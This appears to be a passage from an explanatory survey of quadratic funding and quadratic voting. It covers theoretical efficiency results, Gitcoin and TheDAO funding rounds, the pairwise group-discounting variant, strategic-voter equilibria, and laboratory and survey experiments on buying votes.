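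Freitas and Maldonado (2022), in *Quadratic Funding with Incomplete Information*, consider rules that raise each gift to some power, add the results, and raise the sum to the reciprocal power. They prove that, if everyone gives something, any power other than 1/2 misses the efficient amount. Suppose a hundred people value a project equally. If the power is 2/3, funding stops when another dollar would still bring them $10 of benefit in total. If the power is 1/3, funding continues until another dollar brings them only one cent in total.

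The rule rewards people for combining their contributions. If a hundred people each give 1 to one project, it receives 10,000. If they split into two clubs of fifty, each club receives 2,500. The rule would also reward a person who could pass as a hundred contributors.

### Who covers the deficit

The subsidy grows roughly with the square of the number of contributors. The sponsor pays 90 per cent of the total when there are ten equal gifts and 99 per cent when there are a hundred. For a widely popular project, the sponsor supplies nearly all the money and mainly uses the gifts to learn what people want.

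Buterin and colleagues first assume that an equal tax on everyone covers the deficit and that people ignore the tax when they decide what to give. If they take it into account, they give less. Suppose Gail, Hugh and Iris each pay a third of the subsidy as a tax. Gail gives nothing, because another dollar for the garden would bring her about 27 cents and cost her 33 cents in tax. Hugh and Iris also cut back, and the garden gets about 14 instead of 36. The net gain is about 31, still more than the 27 without a subsidy.

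This problem remains in a large population because each person's share of the benefit from one more dollar shrinks along with their share of the tax. Buterin and colleagues calculate that, if people can also pay to reduce a project's funding, the funding stops growing when another dollar would produce roughly two dollars of benefit. They consider this underfunding moderate, since a hundred identical people relying on private gifts alone would stop when another dollar would produce a hundred dollars of benefit. The problem mostly disappears when a project benefits only a few people and nobody can pay to reduce its funding, or when the contributors don't care about the sponsor's money.

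Letting people give against a project is attractive because some projects do harm. This version subtracts the square root of each opponent's contribution from the sum, and the derivation still gives the efficient amount of funding if people ignore the deficit. Buterin and colleagues leave open whether allowing this is wise, because opponents could use it to take money from unpopular speech.

### When the pool is limited

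A real sponsor has a fixed budget. Buterin and colleagues therefore propose a version that pays only a fraction α of the full subsidy:

*F* = α(Σ√*c*ᵢ)² + (1 − α)Σ*c*ᵢ

With α at one half and the same gifts, the garden would receive 25 instead of 36. But people give less when the subsidy is smaller. For projects with many contributors, people stop giving when another dollar would produce roughly 1/α dollars of benefit. Buterin and colleagues argue that this shortfall is about the same for every such project, so the sponsor still divides the budget among them almost as well as possible.

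Pasquini (2020), in *Quadratic Funding and Matching Funds Requirements*, shows that the shortfall varies across projects. If α is 1/10, giving to a project with two equal contributors stops when another dollar would bring 1.8 dollars of benefit, while giving to a project with a hundred stops at 9.2 dollars. The sponsor could do more good by moving a dollar from the first project to the second. The possible gain is limited, though, because a project with only two contributors gets very little of its money from the pool. The gap between the projects widens as the pool shrinks relative to the subsidy that the full rule would pay.

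Pasquini measured how far a real pool can fall short of the full subsidy, using two 2020 rounds on Gitcoin, a platform that funds open-source software, mostly for the Ethereum blockchain. In the main categories, the full subsidy exceeded the pool within four days. It reached about 12 to 20 times the pool by the end of the first round and about 50 to 120 times by the end of the second. In the first round, 80 per cent of gifts were below $10.

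Halfway through that round, new donors unexpectedly added 25 per cent to the pool in the three main categories. Contributors did not give more in response. The extra money lowered the ratio only slightly, and further gifts soon pushed it up again. Pasquini also estimated how much benefit another dollar would have brought to each project. In one category of the second round, this benefit averaged 25 dollars with a standard deviation of 21, so it varied widely among projects. These estimates come from the pattern of gifts and assume that people give as the theory predicts.

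The sponsor also has to choose α before knowing what people will give. *Some thoughts on quadratic funding*, a post by one of the economists who wrote *Quadratic Funding with Incomplete Information*, notes that a cautious α leaves money unspent. Gitcoin instead scales all the subsidies at the end to use up the pool exactly. Contributors then have to guess the final rate, and a gift to one project reduces the subsidies to the others. The post notes that nobody has proved the efficiency result for this version.

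### Guessing what others will give

The derivation assumed that every contributor knows what the others will give. Freitas and Maldonado found that this assumption matters much more than Buterin and colleagues thought. If people know only their own preferences and the probabilities of everyone else's, the rule gives the efficient amount only in special cases. One is the garden example, where each neighbour's best gift is the same whatever the others give.

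The garden is a special case because of how quickly the benefit of another dollar falls as funding *F* grows. Suppose this marginal benefit is *a*/*F*^η, where *a* is how much a person cares and η measures how quickly the benefit falls. In the garden η is 1/2, so four times the funding halves the marginal benefit. When others give more, people want to give less if η is larger than 1/2 and more if it is smaller. In both cases they have to guess what others will give, and they will often guess wrong.

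Freitas and Maldonado calculated the loss for groups of up to 200 people, each equally likely to have an *a* of 1 or 2. They compared it with the loss under a planner who knows these odds and sets one amount without asking anybody. The planner's amount is also usually wrong, because it doesn't depend on how many people turn out to care a lot.

The results for large groups follow from how people contribute. Since they can't see what others want, each gives in proportion to the square of their own *a*. If the group turns out to care 1 per cent more than expected, the sum of the square roots of the contributions rises by 1 per cent, so funding rises by 2 per cent. The efficient amount rises by 1/η per cent, and the planner's amount doesn't change.

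| η | Rise in the efficient amount | Rise under quadratic funding | Loss compared with the planner's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 4% | 2% | about a quarter |
| 0.5 | 2% | 2% | none |
| 1 | 1% | 2% | about equal |
| 1.5 | 0.67% | 2% | nearly 4 times |

When η is 1.5, quadratic funding's error is twice the planner's, so its loss is about four times as large, just as doubling the temperature rise quadrupled the harm in the office. Freitas and Maldonado note that economists often use this value for private consumption, though it may not hold for public goods.

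In all of these cases except η = 0.5, the loss grows relative to the planner's as the group gets larger. Measured in money, the loss grows at an increasing rate when η is 0.25, levels off when η is 1 and shrinks when η is 1.5. With 200 people and η at 1, for example, the efficient amount is about 300 and the average loss is less than 0.1 under either method, because individual surprises largely cancel out in a group of that size. They would cancel less if people's opinions of a project tended to rise and fall together.

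The comparison also favours the planner by assuming it knows the odds exactly. A sponsor choosing among hundreds of software projects may have little idea what any of them is worth to its users. But contributors need the same knowledge to choose their best gifts, and the arithmetic is hard even with it. *Some thoughts on quadratic funding* gives the example of a thousand people who each give $1. If one gives $2 instead, the project's funding rises by more than $800. According to the post, most people will probably give whatever feels right and hope for a good match. The efficiency result does not cover people who decide this way.

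### Rounds up to 2026

Gitcoin has distributed over $60 million to more than 3,700 projects, according to Gitcoin's *Quadratic Funding* (2026). The table compares one of the 2020 rounds that Pasquini studied with the quadratic parts of two later rounds.

| Round | Matching pool | Gifts | Contributors | Projects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 (September–October 2020) | $500,000 | about $210,000 | 1,234 | 249 |
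| 23 (April 2025) | $600,000 | $95,278 | 9,991 | 235 |
| 24 (October 2025) | $300,000 | $36,657 | about 1,286 | 78 |

People gave 42 cents for every dollar in the matching pool in round 7, 16 cents in round 23 and 12 cents in round 24. Because this ratio has fallen, the rounds have increasingly served to poll people on how to spend the sponsors' money.

Gitcoin no longer relies on quadratic funding alone. In round 23, it added grants that reward past work. Gitcoin (2026) explains that quadratic funding finds promising new projects but gives little support to established ones. Round 24 made about $1.8 million available through six methods. Reviews of that round concluded that quadratic funding alone was "insufficient for reaching deeper, less visible layers" of infrastructure. This weakness is plausible because people rarely give to software they don't know they use.

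New sponsors have also begun using the rule. In April 2026, TheDAO Security Fund opened a round for Ethereum security projects with 500 ether, worth over $1 million, according to EtherWorld's *TheDAO Security Fund's First Funding Round Goes Live with Over $1M* (2026). Late donors added to the pool, and 134 projects shared 638 ether, according to *A Month Focused on Ethereum Security* by Giveth, the donation platform that ran the round. The fund holds more than 75,000 ether left over from the recovery after a 2016 hack, and Gitcoin's *TheDAO Security Fund* (2026) estimates that this will earn about $8 million a year. Such an endowment removes the need to find a sponsor every year, but it does not solve the problem of a pool much smaller than the full subsidy.

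### Discounting similar contributors

The efficiency result also assumes that people give only for their own benefit. If Gail, Hugh and Iris each counted half of the others' benefit as their own, they would give 12.25, 16 and 20.25. The garden would receive 144, four times the efficient amount, and would be worth 144 to them, leaving no net gain. Miller, Weyl and Kanich (2025), in *Fair Decisions through Plurality*, prove that quadratic funding pays too much whenever contributors care about one another. With a limited pool, projects whose supporters are close to each other take money from other projects.

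Miller and colleagues interviewed eight volunteers who had managed rounds on Gitcoin. Six complained that quadratic funding gave too much to the most popular projects, and several called it a "popularity contest". One said some projects were better at marketing than at building anything. Another thought the problem corrected itself over time, because people stopped supporting projects that did not deliver.

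The team had designed a variant for Gitcoin that replaces pairs of people with pairs of groups. For each pair, it separately adds up a project's gifts from people who belong only to the first group and from people who belong only to the second. It multiplies the two sums and adds the square root of the result to the project's subsidy. Support from two groups therefore counts for more than the same support from one. Gitcoin had little information about its contributors, so it treated everyone who gave to the same project as a group. As a result, someone who gives to only one project adds little or nothing to its subsidy.

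In Gitcoin's round 24, a project called Recon ranked fifth in its category by donations but 28th by subsidy, and a co-founder asked why. In the discussion under *GG24 OSS Quadratic Funding Results* (2025), an organiser replied that only nine of Recon's donations, about $150 in total, had qualified for the subsidy, and that four of those came from people who had given to no other project.

Between late 2023 and 2025, round managers on Gitcoin could choose between the original rule, the variant and a mixture of the two. They used the variant or the mixture in 32 of 38 rounds, which paid out about $4 million. All eight interviewees thought the variant divided the money better. Half of them worried that it gave people less reason to take part, because a single gift no longer brought in a large subsidy and campaigning for donations raised less money. One pointed out that it also penalises people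 who independently favour the same projects.

Miller and colleagues then simulated 25 people in five groups deciding how much to give to one public good, with no limit on the pool. The more people cared about one another, the further quadratic funding fell below the best possible result. The variant did better than both quadratic funding and plain donations at every level of concern they tested, even when people cared no more about their own group than about anyone else.

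These simulations assume that everyone fully knows the others' preferences, and they leave out the competition for a limited pool, which is where the interviewees saw the problem. The interviews and the choices of round managers show which rule the organisers preferred, but nobody measured what the funded projects were worth to their users. Weyl also helped to invent quadratic funding, and one member of the team worked part-time at Gitcoin while designing the variant.

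## Strategic voters in small, lopsided and uncertain electorates

The argument for quadratic voting assumed that everyone faces the same chance that one more vote decides the result, and that nobody's own purchases change this chance. But a losing voter may be able to work out, as Bruce could have, how many votes would reverse the result. Lalley and Weyl (2018), in *Nash Equilibria for Quadratic Voting*, studied a game in which voters make such calculations and found that the assumption is false in equilibrium. It is still close enough to true for almost every voter that the side with more at stake nearly always wins in a large electorate.

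### A game between voters

In the game, *N* voters decide on a proposal. A voter with value *u* gains *u* if it passes and loses *u* if it fails, so opponents have negative values and everyone has 2|*u*| at stake. Voters know their own value but not the others'. Everyone knows that the values are independent draws from one distribution, which has a lowest and a highest possible value. Leaving aside refunds, a voter who buys *v* votes (a negative number if they are against) ends up with

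*u*Ψ(*V*) − *v*²

*V* is the total of all votes. Ψ is −1 if the proposal clearly loses and +1 if it clearly wins. When the vote is very close, Ψ rises smoothly with *V* between these values, as if a recount could change the result. The proofs need this smoothing, though Lalley and Weyl conjecture that the results also hold for a sharp majority count.

Each voter buys the number of votes that is best on average, given how the others behave. The earlier buying rule then takes the form

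*u* × E[ψ(*V*)] = 2*v*

Here ψ is the slope of Ψ, and E is the average over everything the voter doesn't know. Half of E[ψ(*V*)] is the chance that one more vote is decisive. *V* includes the voter's own votes, so this chance now depends on how many they buy. The theorems cover every equilibrium in which people with the same value buy the same number of votes.

### When opinion is evenly balanced

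Lalley and Weyl prove that if the average value is zero, votes become almost exactly proportional to values as the electorate grows. In the earlier example of 10,001 evenly balanced voters whose stakes had a standard deviation of $100, a person with $100 at stake bought about 0.45 votes, and the vote total had a standard deviation of about 45 votes. Shifting the total by one standard deviation would cost a single voter about $2,000, so nobody can easily buy the result.

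The number of votes each person buys is inversely proportional to the fourth root of the population. If everyone buys *k* votes per dollar at stake, the spread of the vote total is proportional to *k*√*N*, and the chance that one more vote is decisive is inversely proportional to that spread. Since *k* is proportional to this chance, *k*² is inversely proportional to √*N*. With 16 times as many voters, each buys half as many votes.

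Votes are never exactly proportional to stakes, because the total of the others' votes follows a bell curve and near-ties become less likely as a voter's own votes move the total away from the centre. Someone with $1,000 at stake among the 10,001 voters buys about half a per cent fewer votes than exact proportionality would give. Among 101 voters with the same spread of stakes, they buy about a quarter fewer. This shortfall affects both sides alike if values are symmetric, but it mostly hurts a small group with very large stakes when the other side has many people with modest ones.

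Lalley and Weyl measure the resulting loss on a scale where always choosing the better side scores 0, tossing a coin scores 50 per cent and always choosing the worse side scores 100 per cent. They prove that the loss falls to zero as the electorate grows, and conjecture that it does so at a rate of 1/*N* multiplied by a constant that rises with the skewness of voters' values.

Weyl estimated this constant for an example based on Proposition 8, the 2008 referendum in which Californians banned same-sex marriage. A small minority has far more at stake than anyone else, and Weyl adjusted the views of the rest so that the average value is zero. Lalley and Weyl report a loss of about 4.5 per cent with 101 voters, all of it from same-sex marriage losing too often, and 0.0045 per cent with 100,001. These figures are heuristic. More precise calculations for groups of moderate size gave losses two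 to three times smaller. Weyl estimates that majority rule loses about 24 per cent in this example, and that loss doesn't shrink as the electorate grows.

### When one side is ahead

Suppose 10,001 voters would gain an average of $50 each from a proposal, and no opponent could lose more than $400. If everyone treated the result as certain, nobody would buy votes, because another vote would be worth nothing. A single opponent could then defeat the proposal for a few cents. Supporters would want to guard against this, so it can't be an equilibrium for nobody to buy votes.

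In equilibrium, the supporters' lead is just large enough to deter almost everyone from overturning it, which in this example is about 20 votes. Overturning a lead of that size costs $400, which is worthwhile only for an opponent with almost exactly $400 to lose. If the lead were 10 votes, anyone who stood to lose more than about $100 would gain by overturning it, and a group of this size would contain many such people. If it were 30 votes, overturning it would cost $900, which is more than anyone has at stake. The result would then be certain again, and supporters would stop buying votes.

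Lalley and Weyl call such a person an extremist. An extremist buys votes equal to about the square root of their whole stake, or √(2|*u*|) in Lalley and Weyl's notation, and wins alone. Everyone else buys very few votes, in proportion to their stake. In this example, a person with $100 at stake buys 0.004 votes, and all the ordinary voters together pay about 20 cents. An opponent who would lose $399 buys 0.016 votes, while one who would lose $400 buys 20.

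The chance that an extremist exists must be small but not zero, and the buying rule determines its size. The extremist's last vote costs $40, so it must have a one in ten chance of deciding a matter worth $400. Ordinary voters buy 0.00004 votes per dollar at stake, which is worthwhile only if one more vote has a 0.00008 chance of being decisive. Their votes matter only when an extremist has made the result close, so the chance of an extremist is 0.00008 divided by one tenth, or about 1 in 1,250.

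With twice as many voters, each would need to cast half as many votes to produce the same lead of 20, so the chance of an extremist would also halve. Lalley and Weyl prove that this chance is of order 1/*N*. The loss is of the same order because, in a large group, the worse side wins almost only when an extremist is present. Weyl heuristically estimates the loss as the largest possible stake on the losing side divided by the average stake and by *N*, which again gives 1 in 1,250 here. If the proposal is worth $500,000 to the whole group, the expected loss is about $400, and it stays at that level as the group grows. Without the adjustment to a zero average, Weyl's constant for the Proposition 8 example is slightly more than twice its value in the balanced case.

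So the assumption that all voters share one pivot probability is nearly right for 10,000 people but wrong by a factor of 1,250 for the one who might decide the vote. The equilibrium is also hard to play, because a supporter has to buy a few thousandths of a vote to guard against someone who probably doesn't exist. Kaplow and Kominers doubt that people would do this, and expect social and psychological forces to have more influence on how many votes they buy.

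In a lopsided electorate, majority rule is almost always right or almost always wrong. If the stakes in this example roughly follow a bell curve, about 69 per cent of voters favour the proposal, and a majority vote would almost never make the wrong choice. Quadratic voting does slightly worse because of the extremist. But if most people mildly oppose something that a minority badly wants, as in the park example, majority rule almost always makes the wrong choice, while the loss under quadratic voting still shrinks as the electorate grows.

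Some loss may remain when the electorate is neither balanced nor clearly on one side. In an early draft whose results are largely conjectural, Weyl let the average value shrink in proportion to 1/√*N*, so that the expected lead stays about as large as the chance variation in the total. The loss then levels off instead of vanishing, though it never exceeds 5 per cent of what a perfect rule would gain over a coin toss.

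### Very large stakes and very small groups

The extremist result assumes that stakes have an upper limit. Without one, a larger electorate is likely to contain someone with a larger stake. Suppose that the chance of a stake above some high figure is inversely proportional to the cube of that figure, which Lalley and Weyl consider a reasonable approximation to the distribution of US incomes. Weyl argues heuristically that the stake needed to make someone an extremist then grows in proportion to √*N*. The chance that a given opponent exceeds it is proportional to 1/*N*^(3/2), so the chance that at least one of *N* voters does is proportional to 1/√*N*. A hundred times as many voters would cut the loss to a tenth, compared with a hundredth when stakes are limited. The loss could still be several per cent with many thousands of voters, but it becomes negligible with millions. Majority rule also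 does worse when stakes are so unequal, losing about 43 per cent in a balanced version of the Proposition 8 example with fat tails.

The theorems describe what happens as *N* grows, so they don't cover small groups. According to Lalley and Weyl, Weyl's approximate bounds are essentially uninformative for groups of fewer than about 50. Weyl therefore computed equilibria for small groups under a variety of distributions. Quadratic voting lost no more than 4 per cent of welfare in any example, and much less in most, while majority rule often lost a great deal.

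Quadratic voting can be fully efficient even in a small group. Suppose there are two voters, and each one's stake is equally likely to be anywhere from $100 against to $100 in favour. If each buys one vote for every $20 at stake, the other's total is equally likely to be anywhere from 5 votes against to 5 in favour. An extra vote then has a one in ten chance of being decisive, however many the voter has already bought, so buying one vote per $20 is each voter's best reply. The person with the larger stake always wins. With three voters, the total of the other two is more likely to be near zero than far from it, so people with large stakes buy too few votes, and two mild opponents can sometimes beat a strong supporter who has more at stake than both of them combined. If everyone reports truthfully, the Clarke tax avoids such errors in a group of any size, though it leaves a surplus.

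### When nobody knows how opinion is divided

In all these cases, everyone knows the distribution of values, and so knows which side is ahead in a large, lopsided electorate. Weyl accepts that this is unrealistic and considers electorates in which people are also unsure about the distribution.

Suppose that all voters have the same stake, and that they expect 60 per cent of the electorate to be in favour but are unsure of the exact share. Each person's own opinion is a small piece of evidence about that share, so opponents expect less support than supporters do and think a close result is more likely. By Bayes' rule, an opponent considers an even split 1.5 times as likely as a supporter does, and buys 1.5 times as many votes. If the electorate is in fact evenly split, the opponents win easily. The two sides' votes balance only when about 55 per cent are in favour, so the proposal fails when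 support is between 50 and 55 per cent, although it should pass.

Weyl calls this the Bayesian underdog effect, a term from the economist David Myatt's work on costly voting. A larger electorate does not remove it, because opponents still expect a closer result than supporters do. In this example, majority rule is right every time, while quadratic voting loses a little under 4 per cent if the share in favour follows a bell curve around 60 per cent with a standard deviation of 10 points. The loss stays small because, if the bias grew enough to make the underdog the likely winner, the other side would become the underdog and buy more votes.

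Weyl worked out several versions for very large electorates:

| What voters are unsure about | Loss under quadratic voting | Loss under majority rule |
|---|---|---|
| The average value, when it and individual values follow bell curves | at most 2.2% | none |
| The share in favour, with every share equally likely | at most 3% | up to 25% |
| Support for Proposition 8, with a standard deviation of 5 points | 4% | 47% |
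| Support for Proposition 8, with a standard deviation of 20 points | 1.2% | 7% |

Majority rule does better than quadratic voting when both sides care about equally, or when the likely majority also has more at stake, but far worse when a minority cares much more. Quadratic voting lost at most 5 per cent in Weyl's examples, and he expects it to lose nothing in the limit if neither side is the favourite beforehand. All of this depends on a conjecture about the form of the equilibrium. Weyl is about 75 per cent confident in results of this kind, and has no general bound on the loss.

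### When some voters know more than others

Weyl's bounds do not carry over to cases where one group knows better than another what a decision would do. Liang (2021), in *A Study of Quadratic Voting*, gives the example of a vote on an anti-corruption law, where officials know whether they will have a chance to steal but taxpayers do not.

Suppose a proposed law would stop ten officials from stealing $1,000 each, which would cost taxpayers $20,000 in total, and taxpayers think there is a 40 per cent chance that the officials can steal. Taxpayers then buy votes as if they had $8,000 at stake. If the officials can steal, they know it and buy votes for their full $10,000, so they usually defeat the law. If they can't steal, they don't care about the law and it usually passes, but it has nothing to prevent. Quadratic voting does worse than a coin toss here, however large the population is. Majority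 rule would pass the law because taxpayers outnumber the officials.

Liang also calculated equilibria for an example based on road building in Indonesia, where 2,493 taxpayers and 7 officials vote on spending $500 on extra audits. If corruption is possible, the officials steal $763 and the road loses $1,969 of its value. In two of the three equilibria, the village almost always pays for audits when there is no corruption to find and almost never when there is, which achieves about 0.1 per cent or less of the possible gain over the worst choice. In the third, it hardly ever pays for them. Always paying for audits would achieve 59 per cent of the possible gain, and never paying would achieve 41 per cent.

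In Liang's examples, the better-informed voters want something that harms the group, but quadratic voting can also do badly when they don't. *Balancing Power in Decentralized Governance* shows that with incomplete information it can do worse than linear voting, because the rising price of each extra vote can discourage better-informed voters from buying enough votes to convey what they know. But Weyl sketches a case in which quadratic voting uses information better than majority rule. Everyone has a weak clue about whether a proposal is good for the whole group, and a strong private preference. Under majority rule, people vote on the private preference and the clues are lost. Under quadratic voting, each person's clue slightly changes the number of votes they buy, and in a large group these small changes add up to the right answer, though this is also a conjecture.

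### More than two options

When there are several options and people can only buy votes in favour, they do best to spend everything on whichever of the two front-runners they prefer, because votes for any other option are unlikely to matter. Any two options can then become the front-runners just because people expect them to, and the best option may not be one of them.

The quadratic transfers mechanism of Eguia and colleagues avoids this by letting people buy votes against options as well as for them. It also replaces the majority count with a lottery. If *V*ₖ is the net number of votes for option *k*, that option wins with probability

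*e*^(*V*ₖ) / (*e*^(*V*₁) + *e*^(*V*₂) + … + *e*^(*V*ₘ))

where *m* is the number of options. An option that leads another by 5 votes is about 150 times as likely to win. Eguia and colleagues prove that, as the group grows, the chance of choosing the option with the largest total value approaches one in every symmetric equilibrium, and each person's payment shrinks to zero.

With three options, the average person values the best option more than whatever would replace it, so its net votes are positive. The worst option's net votes are negative for the opposite reason, and in a large group it drops out of contention. The middle option then competes almost entirely with the best one, which the average person prefers, so the middle option's net votes are negative too.

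The lottery also prevents a single extremist from having much influence. If the total number of votes stayed small, each vote would noticeably change the odds, and a large group would buy many more. The total therefore grows without limit as more people take part, and one person who spends all they can afford makes practically no difference. In the two-option game decided by majority, by contrast, the winning side's lead stayed at about 20 votes however many people took part.

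Eguia and colleagues give an example with 300 people and three options. About half value the options at 3, 2 and 0, and the rest at 0, 2 and 3. The second option is worth 600 in total and each of the others about 450. The second option never wins under plurality rule if everyone votes for their favourite, but it wins more than 96 per cent of the time under the quadratic transfers mechanism.

The theorem requires that people have quasilinear preferences and that their values are independent draws from a distribution everyone knows. No two options can have the same average value, and for every option there must be some chance of a voter who values that option and hardly any other. In a large group, these conditions let everyone tell in advance which option is best, though Eguia and colleagues share Weyl's objection to letting someone impose it.

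With two options, the better one still wins in a large group when some people are wrong about the distribution of values, as long as their mistakes are unrelated to their preferences. If people who prefer the worse option also overestimate how much their votes matter, they buy too many and can outvote the rest. The better option can also lose if people's values are correlated, as they may well be among neighbours or members of the same party.

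## What people do when votes cost their square

In the lopsided electorates of the last section, supporters had to buy a few thousandths of a vote to guard against an opponent who probably didn't exist. It is unclear whether real people would do this. But the efficiency argument requires only that people buy votes in proportion to their stakes, even if everybody buys three times as many as theory predicts. The wrong side can win if someone with seven times the stake buys only three times the votes.

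### Buying votes in the laboratory

Goeree and Zhang tested their quadratic charge on 250 people recruited at two Zürich universities, in 10 groups of three and 20 groups of eleven. In each round, every person learned which of two options they preferred and whether that option was worth 10 points (a 75% chance) or 70 points (a 25% chance) to them. They gained that many points if their option won and lost that many otherwise. In the groups of eleven, 70 points were worth about 4.70 Swiss francs.

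For 20 rounds, the groups used majority voting and quadratic bidding side by side. Under bidding, a person could buy up to ten whole votes and received the usual refund. Each group then chose one of the two rules, by majority vote, for 20 more rounds. As in Chen and Plott's test of the Groves–Ledyard tax, the researchers assigned the stakes, so they knew which option was better for the group in every round.

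In the table, 100 per cent means always picking the better option and zero means tossing a coin. The bidding scores come from the groups that chose bidding. The majority scores are calculated as if nobody votes by mistake, which is nearly true, since only 0.7 per cent of votes went against the voter's own preference.

| Group size | Price of *v* votes | Votes predicted for stakes of 10 and 70 | Quadratic bidding | Majority voting |
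|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2*v*²/3 | 1 and 5 | 93.0% | 78.6% |
| 11 | 2*v*²/3 | 1 and 5 | 89.1% | 71.2% |
| 11 | *v*²/3 | 1 and 7 | 84.8% | 71.0% |

Eighteen of the 20 large groups chose bidding, but only four of the ten small ones did. People with low stakes earned more under bidding than they would have under majority voting. People with high stakes in the large groups did not earn more, and at the higher price they earned less.

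Votes rose less than proportionally with stakes. In the groups of three, people with 10 points at stake bought 1.61 votes on average and people with 70 bought 4.39, or 2.7 times as many for seven times the stake. Wherever the higher price applied, people spent roughly the same share of their stake whether it was large or small. Because votes cost their square, spending a constant share means buying votes in proportion to the square root of the stake, and the square root of 7 is about 2.6. Voters who calculate exactly would also buy in proportion to the square root of their stake if votes cost their cube.

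The groups still did well because a group of three can often decide correctly even when votes are not proportional to stakes. One person with 70 at stake outvotes two people with 10 each, by 4.39 to 3.22. Three people with 10 each would win with 4.83 votes, although their stakes total only 30. That would take a group of four, and these groups had three members. The rule did much worse in the rounds that matter most for comparing it with majority voting, where the majority wanted one option but the larger total stake was on the other. It scored 55 per cent in these rounds at the higher price and 43 per cent at the lower one, while majority voting is always wrong in them and scores minus 100.

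Goeree and Zhang can explain most of the bids with a model in which people choose somewhat randomly and overrate their chance of being decisive. The actual chance was already large. In a group of eleven at the lower price, one more vote raised the probability of winning by about one in thirty. The experiment is good evidence that people who pay for votes in a small, evenly balanced group decide better than they would by majority vote. It provides little evidence about a city, where the chance might be one in a million, or about a vote in which one side is known to be ahead.

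Lalley and Weyl summarise this experiment together with a 2014 field study by Juan Camilo Cárdenas, César Mantilla and Román Zárate, *Purchasing Votes without Cash*. They write that votes were "generally linearly proportional to values with some noise", which overstates how well the Zürich data fit that pattern. They give no figures for the field study, so their summary is weak evidence of how close to proportional its votes were.

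### Storable votes and four California propositions

Storable votes are an alternative way to record how strongly people feel about each of several questions. Everyone gets the same stock of votes and can cast extra ones where they care most, but each extra vote uses up the same amount of the stock as the last. In a large electorate, people do best to put all their extra votes on one question, so the simplest version gives each person one ordinary vote on every question and one bonus vote to add to any of them.

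In May 2016, Casella and Sanchez compared this version with a simplified form of quadratic voting in *Democracy and Intensity of Preferences*. They used four initiatives being prepared for the California ballot, on bilingual schooling, immigration checks by police, teachers' tenure and public votes on large infrastructure projects. They recruited 647 Californians through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Participants first said how they would vote and divided 100 points among the initiatives to show how much each one mattered to them.

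Half of the participants then placed a bonus vote. The other half chose between one vote on each of the four propositions, three votes worth 1.2 each, two worth 1.5 each, and a single vote worth 2. These weights are close to those under a squared price, where four credits would buy one vote on each of four propositions, 1.15 on each of three, 1.41 on each of two, or 2 on one. Participants paid nothing for their votes, but they had a reason to care about the result because the researchers promised $250 for every proposition that passed to an organisation working in its favour.

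Both rules gave the same result as a majority vote on all four propositions, although the quadratic votes on immigration split 124.6 to 124.4. Because four results are too few to judge a voting rule by, Casella and Sanchez drew 10,000 random electorates from each half of the sample and counted the votes again. A minority won at least one proposition in about 30 per cent of the electorates using quadratic voting and 35 per cent of those using storable votes. Casella and Sanchez scored the results on the same scale as the table above, using participants' points to measure stakes.

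| Electorates drawn from | Majority voting | Storable votes | Quadratic voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| The storable-votes half | 71% | 85% | – |
| The quadratic half | 94% | – | 98% |
| Both halves together | 89% | 94% | 97% |

Both rules beat majority voting on average in every row, but none of the differences is statistically significant. When the two halves were together, about one in seven of the electorates with a minority victory ended up worse off under each rule than under majority voting.

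Forty per cent of the quadratic participants chose the single heavy vote, though their own points justified it for only 24 per cent. The Californians therefore put too much weight on their favourite issue, whereas the Zürich participants with the largest stakes bought too few votes relative to everyone else. Quadratic voting did better in the simulations when Casella and Sanchez added an ordinary vote on every proposition, which makes it more like storable votes. On this evidence the two methods perform about equally well, and a bonus vote is much easier to explain.

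### Credits in opinion surveys

Most opinion surveys use a Likert scale, on which people mark how strongly they agree or disagree with a statement. They can mark "very strongly" every time. In *Quadratic voting in the wild*, Quarfoot, von Kohorn and colleagues (2017) compared this method with one that gives people a limited budget. In February 2016 they randomly assigned registered US voters to a seven-point Likert survey on ten policy proposals, a quadratic survey on the same proposals with a budget of 100 credits, or the Likert survey followed by the quadratic one. About 1,050 to 1,100 people completed each version. Completion rates were almost the same, at 68 per cent for the Likert survey and 65 per cent for the other two, even though the quadratic survey began with a 90-second explanation.

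People seeing the proposals for the first time took about 132 seconds to vote with credits and 102 seconds to answer on the Likert scale. They revised their answers five times on average when voting with credits, compared with once on the Likert scale. The quadratic votes also clustered nearer the middle. On equal pay for women, for instance, the Likert answers leaned heavily to one end, while the quadratic votes formed a nearly symmetrical hump.

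Part of that change is arithmetic. Someone who spreads 100 credits evenly over ten proposals gets about three votes on each, out of a possible ten, while someone who casts ten votes on one proposal has no credits left for the other nine. The hump therefore doesn't show that opinions are more moderate than they look. The revisions are better evidence, because they suggest that people were weighing one issue against another.

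These surveys test whether credits help people express what they care about. Nobody's credits changed a policy, so nobody imposed a loss on anyone else, and the results can't show that people would pay for harm the way the theory requires.

A more recent pilot in Brisbane, described in Bassetti, Chen and Dias's *Does Quadratic Voting for Survey Research Improve Policy-Making and Decision Outcomes?*, tested whether politicians respond differently to quadratic surveys than to Likert surveys. The researchers randomly gave suburbs one of the two surveys on council business, sent summaries to councillors and recorded how they voted. Councillors' votes tracked residents' preferences about equally well with either survey. On a scale from 0 to 1, a one-point increase in public support was associated with a 0.74-point increase in support among councillors who saw quadratic results and a 0.71-point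 increase among those who saw Likert results. With only about 25 councillors, the pilot could have missed a modest difference, and councillors may follow their party whatever a survey shows.

### Why people vote, and how much they would spend

Suppose that a voter has $10,000 at stake and that one more vote has a one in a million chance of deciding the matter. Under the buying rule, this voter would buy 0.005 votes for a four-hundredth of a cent. Kaplow and Kominers use this example to argue that the rule can't describe real voters in a large election. The expected net gain from taking part is also a four-hundredth of a cent, which doesn't cover the trip to the polling station. People who go anyway must have other reasons, such as civic duty or wanting to tell their friends that they voted.

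Kaplow and Kominers expect the same reasons to determine how many votes people buy. A voter who has queued out of a sense of duty is unlikely to pay only a tiny fraction of a cent, and will probably round up to a dollar. Spending a lot might look like showing off. If everyone buys one vote for $1, quadratic voting becomes one person, one vote, and the town in the park example again rejects the park.

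A minority of voters who round up to one vote would be enough to outweigh the rest. If 250,000 of a million voters each paid $1 for one vote, they would cast 250,000 votes. Kaplow and Kominers estimate that the other 750,000, if they calculated correctly and each had $10,000 at stake, would buy about 0.04 votes apiece, or about 30,000 in total.

They also consider voters who spend more when they care more, without doing any calculation. Someone who cares ten times as much might spend $100 instead of $10, which buys only about three times as many votes. The Zürich participants behaved roughly this way at the higher price. In the vote of three people against one, such spending would let the harmful proposal pass, as a cubic price did.

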